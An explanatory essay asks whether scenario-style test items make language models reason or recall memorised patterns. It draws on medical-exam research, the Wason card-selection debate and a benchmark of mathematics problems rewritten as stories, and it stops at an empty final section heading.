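# Do scenario-based test questions make AI models reason, or recall familiar patterns?

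## What is a scenario question, and what would count as reasoning on one?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and developers mostly use test questions to find out what these models can do. Many of the questions describe a situation, such as a patient with symptoms or an employee who discovers a fraud, and ask what follows from it. The format comes from human examinations, and medical examiners in particular favour it because they want to know whether candidates can use what they have learned. But a model's training text may contain thousands of similar questions with their answers, so a correct answer from a model may not mean the same thing as one from a student.

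Here are two invented questions about the same drug:

> Which respiratory symptom is a common side effect of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure?

> A 58-year-old teacher has had a dry cough for six weeks. She began taking lisinopril for high blood pressure two months ago. She has had heartburn after large meals for years. She has never smoked, she has no fever, and her chest X-ray is clear. What is the most likely cause of the cough?

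The answer to the short question is a dry cough, and the answer to the long one is lisinopril. Test designers call each question an item, which includes its answer options, if it has any, and its scoring rule. The short one is a context-free item. The long one is a scenario item, and its description of the teacher and her cough is called a vignette. Huwendiek, Reichert and colleagues (2017), in *Electronic assessment of clinical reasoning in clerkships*, state the usual view that context-free questions mostly measure factual knowledge, while context-rich ones measure applied knowledge because they present a specific scenario and ask for a decision.

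A matched pair is two items that need the same knowledge and differ in one controlled respect. The match here is a little loose, since the vignette also requires some idea of what else makes people cough. Test writers can tighten it by giving the recall question and the vignette the same list of answers. The Medical College of Wisconsin's 2017 guide sheet, *Writing Multiple-Choice Questions for the Basic and Clinical Sciences*, includes two such pairs.

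Both invented items are open-ended. An examiner who wanted a computer to mark the vignette would add answer options, such as a side effect of lisinopril, acid reflux, pneumonia and heart failure. Options can give the answer away, so the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States (NBME, 2021) tells its item writers to cover them as a check. A knowledgeable candidate should usually be able to answer from the vignette and the question alone.

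A benchmark is a set of test items with a way of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the task is to answer short word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A thousand vignettes like the one about the cough would have high construct validity as a test of clinical reasoning if good scores on them came from clinical reasoning. Where a word like "reasoning" has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers at least specify what it excludes, such as repeating memorised answers.

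Whether a model has memorised an answer depends on its training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network wrongly predicts the next token (a word or part of one). In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. In mathematics and coding, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. The finished model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each from the question and what it has written so far. Newer "reasoning systems" generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The model keeps no searchable file of its training text, but it can reproduce some passages word for word. Researchers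 use the term "contamination" when the training text included test items or equivalents of them.

### Four routes to one answer

Suppose a model reads the vignette and answers "lisinopril". It could have got there in at least four ways.

The model may be recalling the question from its training data. If the vignette, or a lightly edited copy, appeared in a bank of practice questions with the answer printed underneath, the model may have memorized the whole text well enough to complete it. The X-ray and the heartburn would then matter only as the opening words of a memorized passage.

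A model may have learned an association between a cue and an answer. Medical writing mentions lisinopril and dry cough together so often that the drug's name beside the symptom is enough for the model to favour the right answer. It can do this without having seen the question before, and without using the rest of the vignette, including the dates.

A model may apply a familiar procedure to new details. Clinicians learn a routine for a new symptom in a patient on medication: list the drugs, ask which of them can cause the symptom, check that the symptom began after the drug did, and look for signs of something more dangerous. A model that has absorbed this routine from many worked cases can apply it to a patient who appears in none of them. There is some evidence that models do work like this. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied two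 models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, and estimated which documents in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training text had most influenced particular answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For three kinds of simple mathematics problem, they usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. A document tended to have a similar influence on many different problems of the same kind, and the influential ones often demonstrated a method with formulae or code. These models are old and small by the standards of 2026 and the problems were easy, so the finding shows that models can work this way, but not how much today's models do.

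Finally, the model may analyse the case afresh. The invented vignette barely requires this. A harder version might leave out the date of the prescription and mention instead that the teacher forgot to pack her tablets for a month abroad, and that her cough faded while she was away. The solver would then have to recognise that forgetting the tablets amounted to an experiment, because the cough went away after she stopped taking the drug. Most of the work in the harder version is this step of turning a described situation into the problem that needs solving, which test designers can call formulation.

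### Why the routes form a range

Remembering the item and following a bare association are both pattern-matched recall. The model answers from a resemblance to something in training, without using the details that decide this particular case. Fresh analysis is applied reasoning, which means working out which facts of the situation matter and what follows from them. The two categories overlap, so some correct answers can't be assigned to just one.

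All four routes depend on memory. Even the most careful analysis has to recall that lisinopril causes coughs, because nobody can deduce that from the vignette. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fact such as the capital of France is memorised, because it is a specific piece of information, but also general, because a model can use it in sentences it has never seen. Rules of inference are similar, since a model can reach a new conclusion using a rule it took directly from training.

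Merullo and colleagues also tried to measure the range. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model whose training text is public, and measured the curvature of its loss, which is roughly how steeply the model's error rises when a weight changes slightly. Averaged over a large sample of text, curvature is high for components of the network that many inputs share and low for those that serve only a few. The team removed the low-curvature components from three layers and tested the model again. Its ability to recite memorised passages fell to between 3 and 16 percent of the original level. It kept 66 to 74 percent of its performance on arithmetic-heavy mathematics, 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source to consult, 93 to 99 percent on questions supplied with the relevant text, and 95 to 106 percent on logical reasoning, where some scores rose.

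Recall and reasoning lie on a continuum with no obvious dividing line, and a single answer can involve both. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model was asked to add up the sheep in three cities. It wrote the same steps as the original model and found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. They leave open why arithmetic suffers so much. A model of this size may have memorised the sums, or exact calculation may depend on narrow, specialised parts of the network.

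The line between following a familiar procedure and analysing a problem afresh is just as unclear. Doctors call stopping a suspected drug to see whether the symptom goes away "dechallenge", and a model that has absorbed plenty of such cases has a routine ready for the forgotten tablets. Having a routine doesn't make the work trivial, though. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), researchers collected procedures from existing solutions and let reasoning models retrieve them while working on new problems. The models did better in mathematics, science and coding, so recall was helping them reason.

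An item's place on the range can also change without any change to its wording. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) hypothesises that a model first works a task out in written reasoning tokens and later, with more training, comes to do it without them. An item's place can also vary between people. NBME's guide counts recognising a previously encountered situation, including a patient or a case study, as recall, so the cough vignette could test application in one student and memory in another who met the same patient last week. On one view, human reasoning is itself pattern matching, which would make the range continuous for people as well.

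### Three behavioural criteria

A model could reach "lisinopril" by any of these routes, so a tester has to change something and see what happens to the answer. A controlled change of this kind is a perturbation. Three criteria follow, called stability, sensitivity and transfer for short.

Stability means that the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a physics problem, which should have the same solution in academic or business language, with its facts in any order, and with or without extra explanation. For the vignette, a tester might make the teacher a 61-year-old accountant, put the X-ray first and call the drug by a brand name, Zestril. The answer should still be lisinopril. If it changes, the model was relying on wording or other features unrelated to the cause, and its original correct answer is much weaker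 evidence of reasoning. For *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), researchers asked models to infer a person's gender and added context that should have carried no information. The added context changed the answers of every model they tested.

Passing proves less. It makes it unlikely that the model memorised the exact wording, but the association between lisinopril and cough survives every one of these edits, so a model could pass while ignoring the rest of the case. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that asking one model the same question in many contexts can expose artifacts of framing but not errors that the entire training corpus shares, and the same limit applies here. Deciding which details are irrelevant also takes knowledge of the subject. NBME discusses a wheezing 30-year-old who is a farmer. Asthma is still the most likely diagnosis, but some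 lung diseases are linked to farming, so changing "teacher" to "farmer" in the cough vignette would add a detail that may be medically relevant.

Sensitivity is the reverse requirement, that the answer should change when a decisive detail changes. If the teacher's cough had started eight months ago, six months before the first tablet, the drug could not have caused it. Acid reflux would then be the best of the four options listed earlier, and the heartburn, previously a distraction, would be the main clue. A model that follows the association would still answer "lisinopril". Sensitivity is the most informative of the three criteria for a scenario item because it directly tests whether the model used the scenario.

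This test still needs two controls. The first is for stability, because a model that changed its answer after any edit would pass. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tests for both sensitivity and stability in a study of how models analyse data on hospital mergers and prices. A model's estimate should change when the numbers change, but not when the numbers stay the same and the model is told to "show that prices increased". The second control is for background knowledge. A model may fail the vignette only because it has never linked lisinopril with coughing, and that failure would not be evidence about its reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such knowledge separately, which the context-free half of the matched pair does.

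Even with both controls, a pass shows only that the date affected the answer. Examiners often write questions in which the patient started the drug after the symptom appeared, so the model's training data may have included the altered version as well as the original. The model may also be applying a rule about dates that it learned from dozens of such questions. To rule out memory of the altered case, a tester has to find an unpublished change that alters the correct answer.

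Transfer is success that carries over to problems with a different structure. To test for it, the tester writes items that require the same knowledge but set a different task. In one new item, the teacher's doctor might replace lisinopril with losartan, a blood-pressure drug that seldom causes a cough, and the model would have to predict what she should notice over the next few weeks, whereas the original vignette required an explanation. Another item might provide a pharmacy's list of prescription dates and a clinic's log of complaints, and ask which complaints deserve a second look. A model that had learned only what cough vignettes look like would know little that helped with either item. If training raises a model's scores on unseen vignettes from the same test but not on related tests, the gain is a shallow generalization.

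Transfer is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of how different the new problem must be. A tester who cannot inspect the training data cannot be sure that the pharmacy list is new to the model. The best safeguard is a held-out item, which its writers have kept out of the model's training data and development. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a new format may require skills unrelated to drugs and coughs, such as handling tables.

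Philosophers have a more radical objection to all tests of this kind. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that produces sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast stored table. The machine gives the right replies but produces them in the wrong way. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) concedes that such a machine would pass some psychological tests, but argues that finer-grained tests of the processing between input and output could detect it. Scenario items also allow a more practical reply. If a vignette has twenty details and each can take two values independently, there are more than a million versions of it. A model that answers a random sample of them correctly is unlikely to have stored them all. But it may well have stored a compact procedure that covers them, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it used such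 a procedure or analysed each case afresh.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, between three regimes in which a model can get an item right. Memorization is the near-exact retrieval of a token sequence the model has seen before, and it typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. The paper's example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. Comprehension, in the paper's usage, is association between tokens that holds up under paraphrase and minor perturbations. The example is a question about where Sammy might go to be "where the people were". Linking that phrase to "populated areas" is enough to answer it.

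Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Starting from an input *x*, the solver chooses an operation at each step *t* based on its current state, applies it to reach a new state *s*ₜ, and halts at the first step *k* at which a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) shows that the goal has been reached. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on what the solver has found so far, so a fixed list of steps, carried out in the same order whatever the input, does not qualify. In the cough vignette, for example, someone who finds that the dates fit can stop soon afterwards, but someone who finds that the cough came before the drug has to move on to the heartburn. They add that a model computes each token in one pass through its layers, and that this pass has a fixed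 depth and so struggles with searches of unlimited length. This is one reason they attach so much weight to written intermediate steps.

Much of this maps onto the four routes. Remembering the item is memorization, the bare association is comprehension, and fresh analysis is reasoning. A familiar procedure doesn't always fall in the same category. It counts as reasoning while the model still has to choose its steps, but Nwadike and colleagues describe how it can become comprehension with exposure. They suggest that a model that has seen three mathematics questions of a certain style may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it can answer the next by pattern completion alone. If the test items themselves were in the training data, answering them becomes memorization.

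That account is hard to reconcile with their habit of assigning questions to regimes by inspection. They say a model cannot answer a logic question about a preschool programme through memorization and comprehension alone, but that can be true only if the model has not already seen the question. They take one of their examples of comprehension from ReClor, a set of questions from law-school and business-school admission tests, but also list ReClor among the benchmarks that call for reasoning. The same question can therefore fall under any of the three regimes, depending on what the model has already learned.

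The more important difference is that their definition, under which comprehension survives "minor perturbations", does not separate edits that should change the answer from edits that should not. Changing "six weeks" to "eight months" alters only two words, but it makes the case a completely different one. Searching is also different from using the deciding details. An experienced doctor may see at once that the dates rule the drug out, with little or no search, while a model may produce three pages of steps and never compare the dates. Use of the deciding details is the better standard for judging scenario items, because that is what the scenario is there to test.

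Nwadike and colleagues would object that final answers are weak evidence whatever the standard. They grade claims about reasoning by level. Level 0 reports only whether answers are correct, Level 1 adds the model's written steps without checking them, and Level 2 checks each step. All three behavioural criteria belong to Level 0, which undersells them, because comparing the answers to two versions of an item gives information that neither answer gives alone. The paper also proposes a comparison to find out whether the written steps matter. The tester alters a step on which the answer ought to depend, such as an intermediate number, and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. This is like the test with the teacher's dates, except that the tester edits the model's working instead of the patient's history.

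## Do scenarios make human test-takers reason?

Medical examiners used vignettes long before language models were tested on them. They assumed that a case makes a student think in a way that a bare factual question does not. Schuwirth, Verheggen and colleagues (2001), in *Do short cases elicit different thinking processes than factual knowledge questions do?*, tested this by having 20 general practitioners and 20 students think aloud as they answered short cases and factual questions matched to them. They then compared the transcripts on five indicators.

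Two of the indicators are how much the person said and whether they answered immediately. Two more are how much of the given information the person went back to after reading the question, and in what order. The fifth is the type of consideration. In a "true-false" consideration, the person accepts or rejects a statement, such as "lisinopril can cause a dry cough". A "vector" consideration has a direction, for or against an answer, and a magnitude. In the cough vignette, the date of the first tablet is strong evidence for lisinopril, the heartburn is weak evidence for acid reflux, and the clear X-ray is evidence against pneumonia.

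Factual questions led mainly to true-false considerations, and cases led mainly to vector considerations. People also talked for longer about the cases. Students re-read more of the information than practitioners and took it in the order printed, while practitioners rearranged it. This difference in ordering disappeared on the factual questions. Schuwirth and colleagues concluded that short cases lead to thinking that better represents problem-solving ability.

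The extra talking is weak evidence of reasoning, since a case gives people more to talk about. The shift to weighing is much better evidence, because weighing the details of a case is a large part of applied reasoning. Memory could still play a part, though. A student may have learned from a textbook how strongly a clear X-ray counts against pneumonia, and the transcript would not show whether the student recalled this or worked it out.

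### Is an expert's immediate answer recall?

The practitioners gave an immediate answer twice as often as the students. If reasoning has to be slow and explicit, the experienced practitioners did less of it than the students, which is a problem for a format meant to measure clinical reasoning. *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts* (2003) gives a common explanation. When specialists work in their own field, their reasoning has become automatic, and they draw on schemas (organised knowledge of how a kind of case usually goes) instead of deliberately reasoning from causes and rules.

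Such an answer isn't necessarily pattern-matched recall just because it was quick. A quick doctor may have taken in the deciding details at a glance, or may be fixated on a familiar solution. The practitioners' rearranging suggests that they went back to the case to look for particular things, but it is little evidence about the times when they didn't go back. To test those quick answers, someone would have to change a deciding detail and see whether the answer changed too.

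In *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues traced students' reasoning during a real examination. In 2023 they added two case studies, each with several multiple-choice questions, to the family medicine exams at Saarland University in Germany. After each question, they asked students to explain in a text box how they had reached their answer. Six coders read the replies of 210 fifth-year students and classed an average of 87 percent as clinical reasoning. The figure ranged from 73.5 percent on one diagnostic question to 99.1 percent on a question about what to do next. For example, the coders counted the reply of a student who had looked at a lung-function ratio, noticed that an inhaled drug had not reversed the obstruction, and drawn the diagnosis from that, but not that of a student who couldn't tell which of two disorders the patient had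 and "simply took a mixture".

The coders counted applying a known fact as a fast form of reasoning, on the theory that an analysis repeated often enough becomes pattern recognition. This view of expertise is defensible, but it means the 87 percent includes some answers that other researchers would call recall. There were probably few of these, since the fast form made up only 3.5 percent of the replies in the main category of reasoning.

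A bigger problem is that students wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so they may have given a respectable justification for a choice they had made in some other way. Klutmann and colleagues mention that students may be inclined to give desirable replies. Students who showed reasoning were also more likely to answer correctly, but this is hard to interpret because a student who knows more medicine will find it easier both to choose the right option and to explain it.

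### Help from the answer options

The Saarland coders also separated forward from backward reasoning. A student reasoning forward works from the case to an answer without needing the options, while one reasoning backward starts from the options and looks for the one that fits. One student, asked about a patient with acute appendicitis, wrote that surgery should happen as soon as possible, so the patient should fast. Another chose the same course because none of the other options would have been appropriate. Both replies counted as correct clinical reasoning, but only the first showed that the student could have answered without the options.

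Examiners call this kind of help cueing. A student who has forgotten that lisinopril causes coughs may remember it on seeing "a side effect of lisinopril" among the options, or may reach the answer by eliminating the others. An attractive wrong option can also draw a student away from the answer they would have given unaided. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple-choice questions* (van Wijk, Janse and colleagues, 2023) adds that multiple-choice questions encourage students to study for recognition. It compares them with questions that students answer briefly in their own words.

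How much the options give away depends on the question. *How to write short cases for assessing problem solving skills* (Schuwirth, 1999), a guide for examiners, describes a doctor on a house call to a 65-year-old woman with acute abdominal pain. The only options are to send her to hospital or to keep her at home for now. The doctor would face the same choice in practice, so printing the options reveals very little, although a guess will be right half the time. A list of five diagnoses reveals more, because a doctor seeing a real patient has to think of the possible diagnoses without a list.

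Forward reasoning was more common than backward reasoning in both Saarland exams, which counts against the suspicion that students only compare the options with each other. But the share of backward reasoning reached a third on one diagnostic question and fell to about 1 percent on a factual one. Klutmann and colleagues suggest that many students remembered the answer to the factual question. Forward reasoning, as they coded it, is therefore good evidence that a student did not rely on the options, but much weaker evidence that the student worked out the answer.

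### Ratings and scores

Having experts judge the questions is much easier than collecting people's thoughts. In *Comparison of the level of cognitive processing*, Cecilio-Fernandes, Kerdijk and colleagues (2018) classified 4,800 questions from a progress test that Dutch medical schools share. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive skills, to separate questions that require remembering or basic understanding from those that require applying, analysing or evaluating. They put 98.1 percent of the case-based questions in the higher group, and 33.7 percent of the rest. The correlation between having a case and needing higher-level thinking was moderate (0.55, where 1 is a perfect match), largely because so many questions without a case also seemed to need more than memory.

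These figures describe the questions, and nobody observed students answering them. A rater who already believes that questions about patients require application will tend to classify them that way. Raters also cannot know what a particular student has seen before. The 33.7 percent figure is perhaps more useful, because it means a test writer can ask for application without describing a case.

Scores take even less work to collect, but an experiment at McGill University in Montreal shows how easily they can mislead. The dean's office had randomly assigned the 202 second-year medical students in a course to 13 small groups. In the pharmacology part of the course, seven groups (109 students) took quizzes in which 16 of the questions included clinical vignettes. The other six groups (93 students) answered 16 questions about the same facts without vignettes. All the students also answered the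 same 32 additional questions, none of which had vignettes.

The students who got vignettes scored lower than the others both on the matched questions, where the formats differed, and on the 32 questions that were identical for both cohorts. They averaged 60.0 percent against 66.7 on the matched questions, a gap of 6.7 points, and 68.6 against 75.6 on the identical ones, a gap of 7.0 points. Because the gap was about the same when the formats did not differ, it can't be attributed to the vignettes, and it isn't evidence that vignettes make questions harder by demanding reasoning.

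The reason it did worse is unclear. The two cohorts had almost the same average first-year grades, 81.4 and 81.1 percent, and later did about equally well in the midterm and final examinations. The researchers suggest that one cohort may have known less of this material, or that long vignettes may have distracted students and lowered their scores throughout the test, including on the shared questions. In that second case, the vignettes would have caused the worse performance, but not by requiring more reasoning. Giving every student a mixture of the two formats would have removed differences between the cohorts from the comparison.

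Even a clean result would have been weak evidence about reasoning, because of how the teachers wrote the questions. They wanted to know whether vignettes help students remember facts, so they made sure that the same fact was enough to answer both the vignette and the bare version. (The vignettes did not help. When the teachers tested those facts again with bare questions, the cohorts scored 84.9 and 83.4 percent, not a significant difference.) A scenario can test application only if the answer depends on something in it, and students could answer these questions while ignoring the vignette.

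### The dispute over Wason's cards

Psychologists had a similar argument about a much simpler puzzle, the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. They could take the argument further because an experimenter can change the puzzle's story completely and keep the logic the same. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

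The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows anything behind it. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) reports that fewer than 10 percent of college students typically get this right, and that many choose A and 4.

A realistic story can greatly change the result. In a British experiment of 1972, people imagined sorting post and checking that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. The correct choice, equivalent to A and 7, was to turn over the sealed letter and the letter with too little postage, and 81 percent made it. Only 15 percent of the same people solved a version with letters and numbers. Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida later asked students to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, and 75 percent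 succeeded, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Psychologists call this a content effect, and language models show content effects too.

Griggs and Cox (1982) thought that realistic scenarios helped people recall their own experiences rather than reason. They had found that the postal rule did not help American students, who had never lived under such a rule. Another researcher found that it helped older British people, who remembered a similar regulation, but not younger ones. On the memory-cueing hypothesis, people do well when the problem lets them recall experience with its content, with the relationship in the rule, and with a case that breaks it. A student in Florida who can remember a seventeen-year-old with a beer doesn't have to work out which drinkers to check, so their answer comes from something very close to pattern-matched recall.

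Some results fitted the memory hypothesis badly. About 70 percent of people could check a department store's rule that a manager must approve any large sale, although few of them had ever handled the receipts. Rules about familiar food and drink, such as "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin", didn't help. Defenders of the hypothesis explained the second result by saying that nobody has any particular experience of what goes with haddock. A companion study by Cox and Griggs is harder to interpret. InThinking's *Cox and Griggs (1982)*, a revision page for school students, reports that 3 percent of 144 students solved an abstract version, 60 percent the drinking version, and 43 percent a version in which anybody wearing blue had to be over 19. Nobody has memories of the rule about blue clothes, but every student tackled all three problems, so some may have carried the solution over from the drinking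 rule.

Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people use pragmatic reasoning schemas, which are more general than memories of particular events but less general than logic. The schema for permissions contains rules such as "if the precondition is not satisfied, then the action must not be taken", which leads people directly to check the letter with too little postage. People learn this schema from a lifetime of needing permission for things, and they can apply it to a regulation they have never heard of if they recognise the regulation as a permission.

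In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) offered a narrower, evolutionary explanation. Cooperation can't evolve unless individuals can detect cheats, so natural selection should have given humans procedures for detecting them. In a social contract, a person must give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit. The procedure leads people to check who has taken the benefit and who has not met their side of the contract.

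The three explanations make different predictions about how many people will choose the right cards:

| Rule to check | Cued memories | Permission schema | Social contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar regularity, such as drinking orange juice with cereal | Many | Few | Few |
| An unfamiliar permission to enjoy a benefit | Few | Many | Many |
| An unfamiliar permission to do something neutral or unpleasant | Few | Many | Fewer |

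Cheng and Holyoak tested their prediction on students in Michigan and in Hong Kong, where a rule about sealed letters had been in force until about six months earlier. Each student received the postal rule and a rule about immigration forms and cholera, with a reason given for only one of them. Without a reason, only the Hong Kong students did well, and only on the postal rule. If memory explained the content effect, adding a reason should have made no difference. But with a reason, both groups did well on both rules. In a second experiment, Cheng and Holyoak removed the content and asked about an unnamed "action A" that required a "precondition P". Among students who saw this problem first, 61 percent solved it, compared with 19 percent of those who began with a rule about letters and numbers.

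Cosmides agreed that memory cueing was wrong but did not think these experiments had refuted it, because a reason can also bring back memories. A student told that the post office wants more profit may remember the last time stamps went up. And everybody has memories of having to meet a condition before doing something, so the abstract version may cue more memories than the cards do. The objection is fair, but if general experience of conditions counts as a cued memory, the memory account is hard to distinguish from the view that people learn a schema from that experience.

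Her own experiments used rules from invented cultures. One rule allowed only men with a tattooed face to eat cassava root. In one story, cassava was a rationed privilege that a man had to earn, and the tattoo was the requirement. In the other, the rule described what men in different places happened to eat. When the story made the rule a social contract, 75 percent of the Harvard students in the first experiment chose the right cards. In a second experiment of the same design, only 25 percent did so with the descriptive story. The students would have had no memories of anyone breaking a law about cassava. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that people also do poorly on everyday regularities that involve no contract, such as the one about cereal and orange juice. Together these results are strong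 evidence against cued memories of specific events as the main explanation.

They don't distinguish between the other two explanations, since a social contract is also a permission. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby therefore varied the benefit. A tribal law required people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle if they were going out at night, staying home at night or taking out the garbage. The researchers gave each version to 25 students, for whom going out was a treat. The success rates were 80, 52 and 44 percent. The first two versions differ by only two words, and the permission schema doesn't explain the drop. But 52 and 44 percent are still well above the 5 to 30 percent usual for descriptive rules. Either some students saw a benefit in staying home or permissions help a little by themselves.

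Another test reverses the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct cards to turn over are now the man with the tattoo and the man who is not eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still turn over the man who is eating it and the man with no tattoo. In experiments with reversed contracts like this, people mostly looked for cheats and so gave the logically wrong answer. A permission schema could arguably lead them to the same two cards, so the result doesn't favour Cosmides as clearly as she has claimed. But it does mean that the high scores on the ordinary version didn't come from a general grasp of "if" and "then". People were using a procedure, prompted by the story, that happened to give the logical answer for the ordinary rule but not for the reversed one.

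Researchers still disagree about what the procedure is. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that Cosmides had reduced their theory to a single schema, though they had also discussed obligations and causes. *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar* (Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides, 2002) reports the same skill at detecting cheats among a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. That result fits an evolved mechanism, but it also fits learning, since people everywhere exchange things. A later meta-analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird covered 228 experiments. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises its theory, in which intuition picks the cards that match the rule and deliberation finds the possible counterexamples. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird say that they eliminated all but one of 15 later theories. Critics whose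 abstract appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reply that the field is still far from narrowing the theories down that much.

For writers of scenario questions, it matters more whether success with one story carries over to another problem with the same logic. Cheng and Holyoak's second experiment gives weak evidence that it might. Students who had just worked on the abstract permission problem solved the letters-and-numbers problem 39 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for students who did the letters-and-numbers problem first. But the effect of order was not statistically significant, and most students who had the permission problem first still chose the wrong cards.

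## Does putting a problem into a scenario change how well models do?

A familiar story helped people with Wason's card problem, but models tend to do worse at mathematics when the problems are told as stories. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories to create a benchmark called ContextMATH, and tested 61 models (46 open and 15 proprietary) on both versions.

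The team started with the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the harder problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of competition questions. The Scenario Grounding versions keep every number and condition but map each one to something in a story. The Complexity Scaling versions also hide some conditions, so the solver has to work them out from clues. For example, a story might say there are exactly 300 possible pairs of indicator lights instead of saying there are 25 lights. Only the AIME problems have Complexity Scaling versions, because some MATH-500 problems are too simple to hide conditions in.

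One problem from AIME 2025 looks like this in its three forms, slightly condensed:

- *Original:* Count the ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), each at most 3⁶, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Give the remainder when the count is divided by 1,000.
- *Scenario Grounding:* A smart energy system has three components, whose positive output values do not exceed 729 units. The cubes of the three values must add up to a multiple of 2,187. How many settings work? Give the remainder as before.
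- *Complexity Scaling:* Three drones each fly a whole number of steps, which must stay below a threshold that is a power of 3. A flight of 250 steps is allowed and one of 2,000 is not. The drones synchronise only if the cubes of their step counts add up to a multiple of another power of 3. A total of 1,458 fails and 8,748 works. How many settings work? Give the remainder as before.

In the drone version, the solver has to notice that 729 is the only power of 3 that would allow 250 steps and forbid 2,000. The solver also has to work out from the two totals that the other power is 2,187, since 8,748 is a multiple of it and 1,458 is not. This is meant to leave the original problem.

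OpenAI's o1-mini drafted, checked and revised the stories. Three people with advanced degrees in computer science and experience in competitive mathematics then independently reviewed each story. They judged whether it was clear and turned it back into abstract mathematics to see whether it matched the original problem. They also gave it to GPT-5 and Gemini, and if either model failed, they looked for an ambiguity that might have caused the failure.

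### How large are the drops?

Cao and colleagues report that proprietary models dropped by 13 on Scenario Grounding and 20 on Complexity Scaling, and that open models dropped by 13 and 34. They call these numbers "points" in one place and write them with percent signs in another, while the brackets in their tables give relative changes. A drop in percentage points can differ greatly from the relative change. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 81 percent on the original AIME 2024 problems and 57 percent on their Complexity Scaling versions, a fall of 24 percentage points, or 30 percent of its original score.

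The proprietary models' individual scores average 54.2 percent on the original AIME problems, 41.5 percent on Scenario Grounding and 34.0 percent on Complexity Scaling. The reported drops of 13 and 20 are therefore in percentage points, and the relative drops are 23 and 37 percent.

The figure of 34 for open models is also in points, but it seems to come from an uneven comparison. The baseline appears to include the original MATH-500 problems, which are easier than the AIME ones and have no Complexity Scaling versions. On the AIME problems alone, scores for the 28 open models in the paper's main results fell by about 26 points.

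GPT-5 had the best scores on most of the story versions. Its percentages are easier to judge as numbers of problems solved:

| | Original | Scenario Grounding | Complexity Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Both years | 54 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

GPT-5 attempted each item once, with a setting that lets its answers vary between attempts, so some items would change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, even if the story made no difference. Each such change would be like a coin toss. GPT-5 solved five fewer items with Scenario Grounding. Even if no item changed in the other direction, this fall could be chance, because five tosses all land the same way one time in 16 and statisticians usually want a probability of less than one in 20. The fall of ten on Complexity Scaling is much harder to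 attribute to chance, because ten tosses all land the same way only one time in 512. These counts can't support fine comparisons, such as whether stories lowered GPT-5's score more in 2025 than in 2024.

The other models' scores make the Scenario Grounding result more convincing. Fourteen of the 15 proprietary models did worse on the Scenario Grounding versions of the 2024 problems, and all 15 did worse on those of the 2025 problems. Cao and colleagues also wrote two more sets of stories for the 2024 problems. GPT-5 averaged 82 percent over the three sets, close to its 83 percent on the first, so the effect doesn't depend on one unusual set of stories. But all the models answered versions of the same 60 problems, so a few badly rewritten items would lower all their scores. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may lose less.

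### Why might a story lower the score?

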